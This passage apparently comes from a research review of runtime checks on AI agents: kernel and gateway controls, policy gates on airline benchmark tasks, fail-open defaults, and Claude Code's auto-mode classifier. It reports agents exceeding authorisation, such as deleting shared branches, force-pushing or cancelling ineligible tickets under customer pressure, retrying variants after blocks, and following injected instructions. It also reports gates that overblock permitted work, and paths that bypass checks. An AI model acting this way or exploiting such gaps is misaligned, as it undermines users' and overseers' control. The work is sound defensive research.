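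In tests, AgentBouncer reduced the number of successful attacks from 338 to 36 out of 340, and it caused 0.25% of harmless tool calls to fail. It added 47 seconds to an average task, even though a list of 60 pre-approved patterns and a cache of earlier answers handled most requests without calling the model. That delay is tolerable for a coding agent working unattended, but less so for an agent talking to a customer.

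Because *Kairos* sits at the system boundary, it can postpone deciding whether to allow an agent's changes. It holds them in a staging area and checks them just before they take effect, when more of the run is known. If it rejects a change, it has to notify the agent, which would otherwise continue as if the change had happened.

### Counting the actions a check covers

To measure coverage directly, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (*guardscope*, 2026) listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, including calls to remote tool servers, functions inside the agent's program, programs the agent launches, and tasks it gives to other agents. They then worked out which of these paths would pass through a check in each of eight arrangements.

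| Arrangement | Checked | Depends on set-up | Blocked outright | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| The same, with direct network access blocked | 1 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Agent program's own permission checks | 5 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| The same, plus a gateway | 5 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
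| Policy engine inside the agent program | 5 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, misses only one path, a function that runs entirely in the memory of the agent's program. Checks inside the program cover that path. Five paths bypass every check above the kernel, even if a developer combines all of those checks. Adding a gateway to the program's own checks gives the policy more information but covers no more paths. Gateways were still the largest group among the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified.

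The researchers based the table on an analysis of designs and listed the paths in discussion with two AI models, so they may have missed some. They also ran each arrangement with real software, replaying 15 fixed actions without a language model. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and they compared its log with the control's own records. Before each run, the control had to refuse a forbidden test action, so that a control still starting up would not seem to miss actions it normally checks. The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table is untested.

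With both the program's own checks and a gateway in place, the controls checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and opening network connections. ActPlane, the kernel-level control, missed all seven tool calls and one network action but checked the remaining seven actions. Its total of 7 out of 15 is well below what a kernel-level control could check in principle, because such a control covers only the kinds of event its developers have connected it to.

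Together, the two arrangements would have covered 14 of these 15 actions. Toyoda and colleagues didn't test that combination, but they recommend pairing checks inside the agent's program with checks in the kernel. They also stress that coverage doesn't measure whether a check's verdict is correct.

### ActPlane

*ActPlane* tested whether agents followed the rules, beginning with 1,361 policies from the instruction files of 64 software projects. Software could observe compliance with 83% of these policies by looking at commands, files or network connections. But about three quarters of the observable ones depended on the project or the task. For example, "Run the tests before committing" doesn't specify which command runs the tests.

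An agent working on the project usually knows, so ActPlane lets the agent write the concrete rule. In a Python project whose tests run with the command `pytest`, it could look like this:

```
rule run-pytest-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
  if AGENT unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
  since write "**/*.py"
  because "The code has changed since the last passing test run."
```

This rule stops the agent from committing code unless the tests have passed since the last change to a source file. ActPlane turns the rule into a check inside the Linux kernel and sends the text after `because` back to the agent. Like Tether, it tracks earlier events with labels that follow the data.

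*ActPlane* lets an agent add rules that restrict its own actions, but not remove or weaken any that were in force before it started. It relies on those earlier rules for safety and treats the agent's own rules as help for a cooperative agent. The part that runs in the kernel has about 1,800 lines of code, so it comes much closer to meeting Anderson's third demand than the Honeywell system did, although it depends on the rest of the kernel being sound.

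The main test used 38 rules from the collected files. For each rule, a model produced two recordings of compliant work and three of violations, for a total of 190. The researchers replayed each recording with a check in place and let the agent continue for up to five more steps. A violation counted as corrected only if the agent then complied. The 76 misses reported earlier for the pattern matcher therefore include a few violations that it flagged without changing what the agent did.

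| Check | Correct outcomes | Violations corrected (of 114) | False alarms (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reviewing each call | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Pattern matcher | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

An LLM judge scored the outcomes, and the researchers found no mistakes when they reviewed 50 random verdicts and the ones the judge had flagged. The ranking stayed the same with a second model. ActPlane's lead came mainly from indirect violations, which happened inside a program the agent had launched. The checks did about equally well on direct violations, where the agent broke a rule through a tool call. Two of the three violating recordings for each rule were indirect, so the lead would probably shrink where most violations are direct.

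The result depends only partly on where the check sits. ActPlane detected about three quarters of the violations with or without explanations, but the agent then complied in 97.7% of detected cases when it received a reason and in 31.4% when it received only a refusal. Adding explanations also raised the number of false alarms from 1 to 18. Perhaps an agent is more likely to abandon permitted work when it receives a convincing but mistaken reason.

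Overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18 false alarms, and overly narrow ones caused misses. When the researchers showed the rule-writing model the 28 uncorrected violations and let it revise each rule once, 26 were corrected. They reran only those 28 recordings, so the effect of the revisions on false alarms is unknown.

The researchers also ran ActPlane on 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks designed to lead agents into unsafe actions. Without it, agents behaved unsafely in 106. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. In the other 28, the harm lay in the wording of a message, the contents of a file, or a change inside another service, which an operating system has the least information about.

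ActPlane is much faster than AgentBouncer because it applies fixed rules instead of consulting a model. It added 1.9% to the running time of replayed agent work with 32 rules loaded, and at most 8.4% to a demanding software build with 100 rules. No action triggered a rule during these tests, so the timings exclude the extra turns an agent takes to respond to a refusal.

### When the check itself fails

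A check can crash, freeze or lose its network connection, so the system needs a rule, set in advance, for calls that receive no verdict. It can let them run (fail-open) or refuse them (fail-closed). The software on the agent's side has to apply this rule, since the policy service may be unable to answer.

The argument for failing closed is that a fault should never count as permission. If the refund check fails open, an outage removes the 200-dollar limit until somebody notices. *Faramesh* (2026) therefore treats a crash or time-out as a refusal and lets no action run without an explicit permit.

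The argument for failing open is that stopping can also do harm. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) fails closed and acknowledges that an attacker who kept the network down could halt every agent in the affected area. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), on robots, also fails closed by default but warns that halting can cause failures when timing is critical.

When a check is unavailable, a system can block some actions and allow others. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) describes a system that refuses high-risk actions when the check times out but lets lower-risk ones proceed if it logs them and alerts someone. A shop could hold refunds during an outage and still let the agent look up its opening hours. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a similar gate for robots, which fails closed for ordinary tasks, but a few emergency actions, such as stopping or releasing a dangerous grip, can be approved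 in advance.

Defaults matter here because operators often leave them unchanged. Oathpost fails open with an alert unless the operator chooses otherwise, even for agents whose policy is set to "enforce". A call can lack a verdict even without an outage. Oathpost evaluates each policy with two separate engines and returns no verdict if they disagree. In five of Shaw's 1,360 generated test cases, the coding-agent hook couldn't encode the call and never queried the policy service. Fail-closed sessions refused these calls, and fail-open sessions didn't stop them.

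In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested the fail-closed setting by crashing the policy service, its database and its cache while agents were making calls. Across 17,810 calls, including some made with no fault, every fail-closed call that ran had a recorded approval, because the service stores each decision before it answers. Storing the decision took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's agents could get about 58 decisions a second before delays became long.

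Whether the service stores a decision before or after sending it matters to anyone who later has to account for a refund. When Shaw set the database to confirm each record before it was safely on disk, crashes erased the records of seven decisions that the service had already sent. The remaining records still passed their integrity check, so an auditor would have found no sign that anything was missing. Storing the record first prevents this, but it can leave a recorded approval for a refund that never went out. In a larger set of fault tests, 3.6% of decisions arrived after the two-second limit at which the agent's software stops waiting, and a fail-closed agent would have refused those calls even if the record showed an approval.

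## Gates that read the record before a change is made

Many of the airline's rules depend only on stored records, so ordinary code can apply them. Reddy and colleagues define a deterministic gate as a function of three inputs:

```
g(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject
```

The gate only reads data, and the same inputs always give the same answer. For cancellations, it could be as short as this:

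```
if tool is not cancel_reservation:       allow
r = the reservation named in the arguments
if any flight in r has departed:         reject, "part of the trip is flown"
if r was booked less than 24 hours ago
   or the airline cancelled the flight
   or r is business class
   or r has insurance:                   allow
otherwise:                               reject, "no cancellation condition holds"
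```

For the customer with the two-day-old economy ticket and no insurance, the gate reaches the last line and rejects the call. The tool never runs, and the agent receives the reason for the rejection instead of the tool's result.

The database doesn't record the customer's reason for cancelling, so this gate allows any insured ticket to be cancelled and leaves the agent to judge whether the insurance applies.

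Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, describe a run in which a customer asked to cancel a ticket that met none of the conditions for cancellation, and the agent tried to cancel it. After the attempt was rejected, the agent explained to her why none of the four conditions applied, and it passed the task.

Reddy and colleagues used three gates in addition to the cancellation gate. One rejects changes to the number of passengers, one rejects baggage updates that break the allowance, and one rejects a write to any record the agent hasn't read in the session. If a gate crashes, the call goes ahead.

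The researchers also had to remove rejected calls from the record before the benchmark scored a run. The scorer replays the agent's calls on a fresh database that has no gates, so replaying the full record would have carried out the cancellations that the gates had stopped.

### What four gates changed

Reddy and colleagues built the gates to stop silent policy violations, which are forbidden writes that a tool carries out without returning an error. An operator won't know to rerun the task, because nothing in the trace signals the failure.

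Not all of the 78% of gpt-4o-mini's failures that left a wrong database and no error were forbidden writes. Changing the wrong flight or never making a required change has the same result. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) tested six other models on the airline tasks and estimated that explicit policy violations account for about a quarter of failures.

Reddy and colleagues ran all 50 airline tasks with and without the gates, then repeated the gpt-4o-mini test with new random seeds.

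| Agent | Runs per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeated | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

Tripling the number of runs hardly narrowed the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 50 tasks. Nobody has repeated the GPT-5.2 test, and its interval nearly reaches zero. The gates also made gpt-4o-mini more consistent, raising the share of tasks on which it succeeded in all five attempts from 8% to 26%.

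A gate can only help in a run where it rejects something, so the gain should depend on how often that happens and how much it helps when it does. With gpt-4o-mini, at least one gate fired on 26 of the 50 tasks. Success on those tasks rose by 19.2 points, from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose by 5.0 points, which could easily be chance. Weighting each gain by its share of the tasks recovers the total:

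```
0.52 × 19.2  +  0.48 × 5.0  =  10.0 + 2.4  =  12.4
```

About ten of the 12.4 points therefore come from tasks where a gate fired. GPT-5.2 shows the same pattern, with its success rate rising from 33.3% to 66.7% on the 18 tasks where a gate fired and falling slightly on the rest.

A gate therefore does little for a model that rarely attempts a forbidden write. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 16 rules that a model had translated from the airline policy. The rules raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%, but the smaller Qwen3.6-35B's rise from 73.0% to 75.5% could have been chance. When the researchers replayed the ungated runs, the rules flagged 24% of the large model's runs and 3.5% of the small one's. The small model still made many wrong writes, but most were calls that the policy allowed, with the wrong flight, payment method or passenger details.

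*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen models on airline, retail and telecom tasks, with rules written in the proof language Lean, and found even fewer violations. Without the gate, the replay found at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With the gate, it found none. Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% with the gate, a difference that chance could explain. Violations were so rare that preventing them could do little to raise task success.

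A gate can remove many violations even where success barely changes. Yu and colleagues used a small open model that broke the airline policy in 234 of its 353 writes, counting each write that lacked its own confirmation as a violation. Under the NOMOS gate, it broke the policy in 3 of 116 writes. The total number of writes fell by two thirds, but the number of compliant writes fell only from 119 to 113.

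### A rule that is wrong every time

A model that misreads the baggage policy one time in ten will mishandle about a tenth of baggage requests, but a gate with the same error in its code will mishandle every request the error affects. Rerunning the task won't help, because the gate will apply the same faulty rule each time.

Reddy and colleagues audited their gates by comparing rejected calls with the benchmark's answer key. They counted a rejection as correct if the blocked write wasn't in the key. The audit also covered a fifth gate, for basic economy tickets, which they had left out of the main tests.

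| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Precision | Change in success when removed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation conditions | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |

The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 rejections, although it was based on the same policy as the other gates. The read-before-writing gate's 20 mistakes are less serious, because the agent was about to make the right change without having read the record, and it could read the record and try again.

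Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced almost all of the gain. The last column is weak evidence for this. Removing the passenger-count gate raised success by 4 points, even though that gate fired only nine times in the pooled runs and was right every time. Much of that change must be noise, and the cancellation gate's 2-point change is even smaller. The cancellation gate's 161 correct rejections are better evidence, and so are the results on a task in which the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Across several settings, agents solved that task in 16 of 16 runs with the gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them.

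Gates that a model writes have an extra source of error, because the model can turn the same policy into different code each time. Each version behaves consistently once it is running. The rules that Zhang and colleagues used blocked none of the 49 writes in the answer key, but when they had the model translate the policy again, the new rules blocked 10, mainly because they were stricter about basic economy tickets.

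*PolicyGuard* shows that overblocking can sharply reduce the number of tasks a capable agent completes. It tested ToolGuard's Python checks and counted the airline tasks that an agent completed in all four attempts. With the checks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's total fell from 36 to 29. It completed one more task where it should refuse, but tasks where it should make a change fell from 13 to five. GPT-5.4 completed three more tasks overall with the checks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed two fewer.

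*PolicyGuard* presents a competing system, so it had no reason to tune ToolGuard carefully. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests agents against manipulative customers, got a much better result with ToolGuard. In those tests, ToolGuard rejected 109 of 1,541 writes and never permanently blocked an authorised call in a harmless conversation. A developer can't infer the precision of a new set of gates from either result, and has to audit the rules that will run.

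### Tools that already check the rule

Reddy and colleagues also tried gates on eight retail tasks, where the tools enforce many of the rules themselves. Successes fell from 40 of 64 runs to 37. The drop may be due to chance, but they traced much of it to a bug that rejected corrected calls the tool would have accepted. On BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, their gate never fired in 200 entries. They recommend leaving out the gate where a tool already enforces the rule.

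This applies to individual rules, not whole domains. The retail tools check an order's status, but they can't check whether the customer confirmed the change. Yu and colleagues included such rules and found that 188 of 611 retail writes broke the policy without a gate, compared with 40 of 582 with one.

Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the gates from the airline policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks, which further weakens the airline results. Their repeat reused those tasks with new seeds. They looked for a second benchmark with permissive tools, exact rules and tasks that tempt agents to break those rules, but didn't find one. The choice of tasks matters a great deal, since the same gates gained 30.0 points on eight tasks picked for this kind of failure. Zhang and colleagues got a similar gain with their own rules and a different model, so the result doesn't depend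 on one team's code. But they also used the airline tasks, and they adjusted two rules after comparing them with the answer key.

### After the rejection

After a gate rejects a call, the agent still has to finish the task. In one airline task, the same gate repeatedly blocked gpt-4o-mini, which failed all five attempts. Even on the tasks where gates helped most, two thirds of gpt-4o-mini's gated runs failed. On three tasks where gates fired, GPT-5.2 did worse with them than without.

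Some of the benefit may come from the explanation rather than the block. Reddy and colleagues didn't separate the two effects, but Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B the same rules in different forms and ran each form 100 times.

| How the rules reached the agent | Task success | Forbidden writes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 39% | 26 |
| Rule results shown alongside the records | 52% | 4 |
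| Warning, after which a repeated call runs | 49% | 8 |
| Gate | 54% | 0 |

Showing the agent how the rules applied to the record produced most of the gain in success. The differences among the last three rows are small enough to be due to chance. Only the gate stopped every forbidden write. With a warning, the agent could still give in to pressure from a customer. In one run, the customer claimed that a representative had promised the cancellation. The agent received the warning, acknowledged that the ticket didn't qualify, and wrote "since a verbal assurance was made by a colleague, I will proceed".

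Sankar and colleagues compared a refusal that gave no reason with one that named the broken rule and suggested what to do. Agents given no reason often repeated the call, and one small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions. Across the five models, the more detailed refusal cut blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised the number of actions later completed properly from 34 to 48. Task success rose by 2 points, which could be chance.

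They also had Lean search for a small change that would make a rejected call acceptable, such as sending a refund to the original payment method. It found one for 88 of the 252 calls that had failed because of a bad argument, typically in 2 milliseconds. The search ran after the conversations had ended, so no agent has yet received these suggestions. A permitted refund isn't always the one the customer wants, so an agent that received a suggestion would still need to ask the customer.

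### Right by luck

Suppose a customer says that she booked this morning and wants to cancel, and the agent cancels without opening the reservation. If she is telling the truth, the final database is correct and the run passes the benchmark, even though the agent would also have cancelled for a customer who lied.

Rabinovich and colleagues call this a near-miss. To find such cases, they take ToolGuard's code for a write and run it on the recorded call. Whenever the code reads a record, they search the earlier part of the trace for that read or another that would have given the same information. If the trace has neither, the agent acted without a fact that the policy required it to check.

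Six models each attempted 50 corrected airline tasks four times. Depending on the model, 8% to 17% of the runs that contained a write reached the right final state without a required check. These runs count as unexplained decisions rather than forbidden writes, because they broke no rule about the outcome but the agent had no evidence for what it did.

The figure depends on the details of the method. One researcher labelled about 400 runs by hand. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched those labels exactly, but only 35% to 41% of the runs flagged by GPT-5.1-Codex's code were real near-misses. The check that agents skipped most often was a flight's current status before a rebooking, and the researchers had added a dedicated tool for that check to the benchmark. Agents could also get the status from a flight search, but the rate might have been different without the added tool.

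*PolicyGuide* instead counts individual writes in successful runs. Without a guard, 25.4% of airline writes and 47.6% of retail writes lacked a required read. These rates are higher partly because the denominator excludes failed runs.

The cancellation gate makes the airline example safe because it looks up the booking time even if the agent has not. An agent that skipped the lookup still does not know the booking time, and may give the customer a reason it never checked. A read-before-writing gate forces the agent to open the record, but does not force it to use what is in it.

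### Records that change after the check

All these gates depend on the record staying the same between the check and the write. In the airline tasks it does, because only the agent changes the database. At a real airline, the boarding system might mark the first leg as flown after the gate has found that no flight has departed but before the cancellation runs.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested ways to close this gap. They used 16 operations, such as restarting a job or granting someone a role, on a PostgreSQL database that another process was changing. Some of that process's changes made the pending write unsafe, while others were harmless. For instance, if an agent is about to publish a data snapshot, a newly failed validation should stop it, but a new entry in an audit field should not.

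A common protection gives each record a version number that goes up with every change. The write then succeeds only if the number is still the one from the earlier read. For a cancellation, this would be:

```
UPDATE reservations SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE id = 'R1' AND version = 17
```

The alternative is to put the rule itself into the write:

```
UPDATE reservations SET status = 'cancelled'
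WHERE id = 'R1' AND cabin = 'business' AND any_leg_flown = false
```

Either way, the database tests the condition on the row as it makes the change. Zheng and colleagues timed the other process to interfere at the worst moment.

| Protection | Unsafe writes, share of all attempts | Harmless changes that blocked the write |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Check first, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% |
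| Block if anything in the database has changed | 0% | 100% |
| Block if the record's version has changed | 0% | 80% |
| Rule inside the write | 0% | 0% |

When the test forced every change into the gap between the check and the write, a separate check, which is how an ordinary gate works, did no better than no check at all. That gap normally lasts well under a millisecond. When changes came at random times, a separate check let through unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. With no check, the rate reached 66.0% under one heavy load, because the agent was acting on what it had read before it began reasoning. Reading the record again just before the write removes most of the danger, and the remaining risk matters mainly for records that change often and for serious mistakes.

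A version check can also fail if the model supplies the version number. When the agent had to copy the number into its call, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, compared with none when the surrounding program stored it. In 43.7% of its calls, Phi-4-mini wrote a number other than the one it had seen. The check passed if the other process happened to raise the record's version to that number.

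Putting the rule inside the write enforces only the conditions written into that rule. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers that their rules didn't cover, such as an approval that had since expired, and the rules stopped none of them. The version check caught the three that involved a change to the record itself, but missed the two that involved a change to a different table. In one of those two, a file gained a new user just before the agent deleted it.

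Adding the condition "and nothing refers to this file" to the deletion fixed that case only if the new reference was already saved when the deletion began. If the two operations overlapped, the database could check the condition against a slightly older view of the data, and the deletion went wrong in all 100 trials. No deletion went wrong when both processes had to lock the file's record before doing anything else, which added about 0.2 milliseconds. The lock works only if every program that can add a reference also uses it, so the gate's author can't make this repair alone.

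This kind of block can confuse an agent because the call was correct when the agent last read the record. Zheng and colleagues tested four small open models on cases where a retry would be unsafe. When the agent was told only that the version had changed and saw a possibly outdated copy of the record, it retried 48.2% of the time. The rate fell to 26.6% when the agent saw the current record, and to 5.2% when it was also told that a required condition no longer held. Naming the condition and its current value lowered the rate to 1.6%.

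## Models that approve or block actions

A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches", the separate lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* takes this example from the company's incident log and notes that the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A gate could look up when each branch last changed, but it could not look up whether the request covered the shared copies.

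A person or a model therefore has to compare the action with the request. Claude Code originally asked the user before most commands and file changes. Auto mode passes most of these decisions to a second model, called the classifier. Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026, the same day Willison published *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans.

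### How auto mode reaches a verdict

Claude Code first applies the user's allow and deny rules. Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to permit any code, such as one that approves every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

Next, Claude Code approves read-only actions and edits to files inside the project folder, except some protected files. Anthropic doesn't check these edits because developers can review them later through version control, and doing so would slow routine coding.

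The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. Its instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as mass deletion in cloud storage. They also include narrow exceptions and describe the systems the user trusts. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. For example, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a batch deletion, and "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction to make the fix.

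The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a one-word verdict without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter allows the action, the action runs. If the filter blocks it, the model receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and this second verdict is final.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach and not work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user. The limit matters because each retry gives the classifier another chance to miss an action it should block. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of three attempts would pass 43% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only an illustration.

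An unattended run has no user to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, Claude Code still blocks the action but now lets the agent keep working, so the agent can keep trying variants. If the classifier returns no usable verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

### What the classifier does not receive

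The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the results of its calls. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent's justifications can't influence the decision, for example a claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It removes tool results because they can contain hostile instructions from a file or web page. If the agent follows an instruction in a file to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier can block that call without reading the file, because the user never asked for the passwords to be sent.

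When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results to the classifier's input, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions users had plainly requested.

Without tool results, the classifier may be unable to determine what a command affects. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier has no way to determine whose job it is, or whether the agent found the ID in a query result or made it up. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, using a checker modelled on the one in Qwen Code, which also leaves out tool results. Even when the request stated exactly whose jobs the agent could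 cancel, the checker approved 60% of the forbidden cancellations, compared with 4% when tool results were added.

Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the missing facts without relying on the agent to report them. When a command could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that such changes, made after tests by Apollo Research, cut the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%.

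Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents against hostile instructions hidden in content they read. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on recent Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with the checks switched off, so the test could show little about what auto mode adds. An automatic reviewer made a larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, where the attack success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer. Willison wrote that he would like to see more independent confirmation that no attacks succeeded in auto mode.

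### What 52 overeager actions can show

In March, Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for both stages together.

| Test set | Error | Fast filter | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

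The slower stage reviews only what the filter has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the filter missed. It removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also released roughly one in nine of the overeager actions the filter had caught. Without it, auto mode would block about one harmless call in twelve.

The 17% miss rate corresponds to about nine of the 52 actions. A Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions from small samples, shows how much chance could have affected it:

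```
p = 9/52 = 0.173     n = 52     z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

interval = [ p + z²/2n  ±  z × √( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)
         = (0.210 ± 0.109) / 1.074
         = 9% to 30%
```

The true rate for actions of this kind could therefore be anywhere from about one in eleven to nearly one in three. The interval doesn't account for bias in how Anthropic chose the actions. An employee had refused each one or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the fast filter and to choose the classifier's inputs, which probably makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new cases.

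In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated partial consent as full consent. For example, one user told the agent to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent tried a force push, which overwrites the history on the server. The request was related to the action but didn't mention overwriting anything. In other cases, the classifier treated one earlier approval as permission for later, similar actions. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

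Under the current documentation, consent must be more specific. To clear a block, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" isn't enough unless the user also names the branch. An approval normally covers one action. The classifier also considers restrictions such as "don't push", but it has to find them in the conversation each time. If Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message, the restriction can be lost. A deny rule remains in force because the program stores it separately.

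### How well people do the same job

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's March figures and 97% in its August figures. Most prompts concern safe commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they read plans more closely than single commands.

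Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through each tester's coding task, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester approved, and in six the tester blocked a command that auto mode approved. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

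Anthropic, which sells auto mode, ran this comparison, and the setting differed from real work. The testers used a prepared environment and had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. The dangerous command was an obvious one that Anthropic had inserted. Overeager actions are harder to judge because they grow out of the task and can look like reasonable next steps. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in these sessions, so readers can't weigh the 89% against its false alarms.

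People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Yan's figures imply that participants who reviewed every action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach, slightly more than an automated reviewer did. However, they had just practised on examples and saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which involved a problem, whereas Claude Code users may see hundreds of routine prompts before a dangerous one.

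Approval prompts can also omit information people need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval of everything. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

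Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded these sessions and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

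### Requests that leave the limits unstated

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much higher miss rate in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, delete stored files or clean up branches. Some requests named the target exactly, while others referred to "the stale jobs" in a range where the answer key allowed action on only some of them. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. The answer key ruled out 142 of these, but auto mode let 115 of the 142 run, a false negative rate of 81%, with an interval of 74% to 87%.

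Part of the gap between 81% and 17% comes from actions the classifier never reviewed. When the agent couldn't find the expected command, it often edited the project file that held the list of jobs or stored objects. Auto mode approves edits inside the project, so all 51 forbidden edits of this kind went through. This route depends on the test environment, because editing a local file wouldn't delete anything from most companies' cloud storage. But such edits would matter in projects whose files control live systems.

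Of the 91 forbidden actions that the classifier did review, it allowed 64 (70%). It also blocked 32% of the authorised actions it reviewed. Ji and colleagues had deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, with similar names, whereas Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work and included only actions that somebody had recognised as a problem. Because the cases differ in kind, one study's rate is not an estimate of the other's.

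The answer key explains more of the gap. Yang and colleagues reran the 128 tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, which attempted 143 forbidden actions in total. For 132 of them, the rule against the action appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool result. One request asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but nobody had told the agent or the checker about this limit.

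The 81% is therefore a poor measure of how often auto mode fails to enforce a limit it has been given. Some of the approvals were still wrong, however. Anthropic instructs the classifier that a vague request doesn't authorise whatever the agent chooses, so doubt about whose files to delete should have led to a block.

In the November test, the checkers approved 54% of forbidden actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. None blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than authorised ones. The Claude Code figure is based on only 24 forbidden actions, and repeated checks approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

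Using a stronger model didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code they fell from 10 to 1, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer at the slower stage and the product treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

### Writing the limits down

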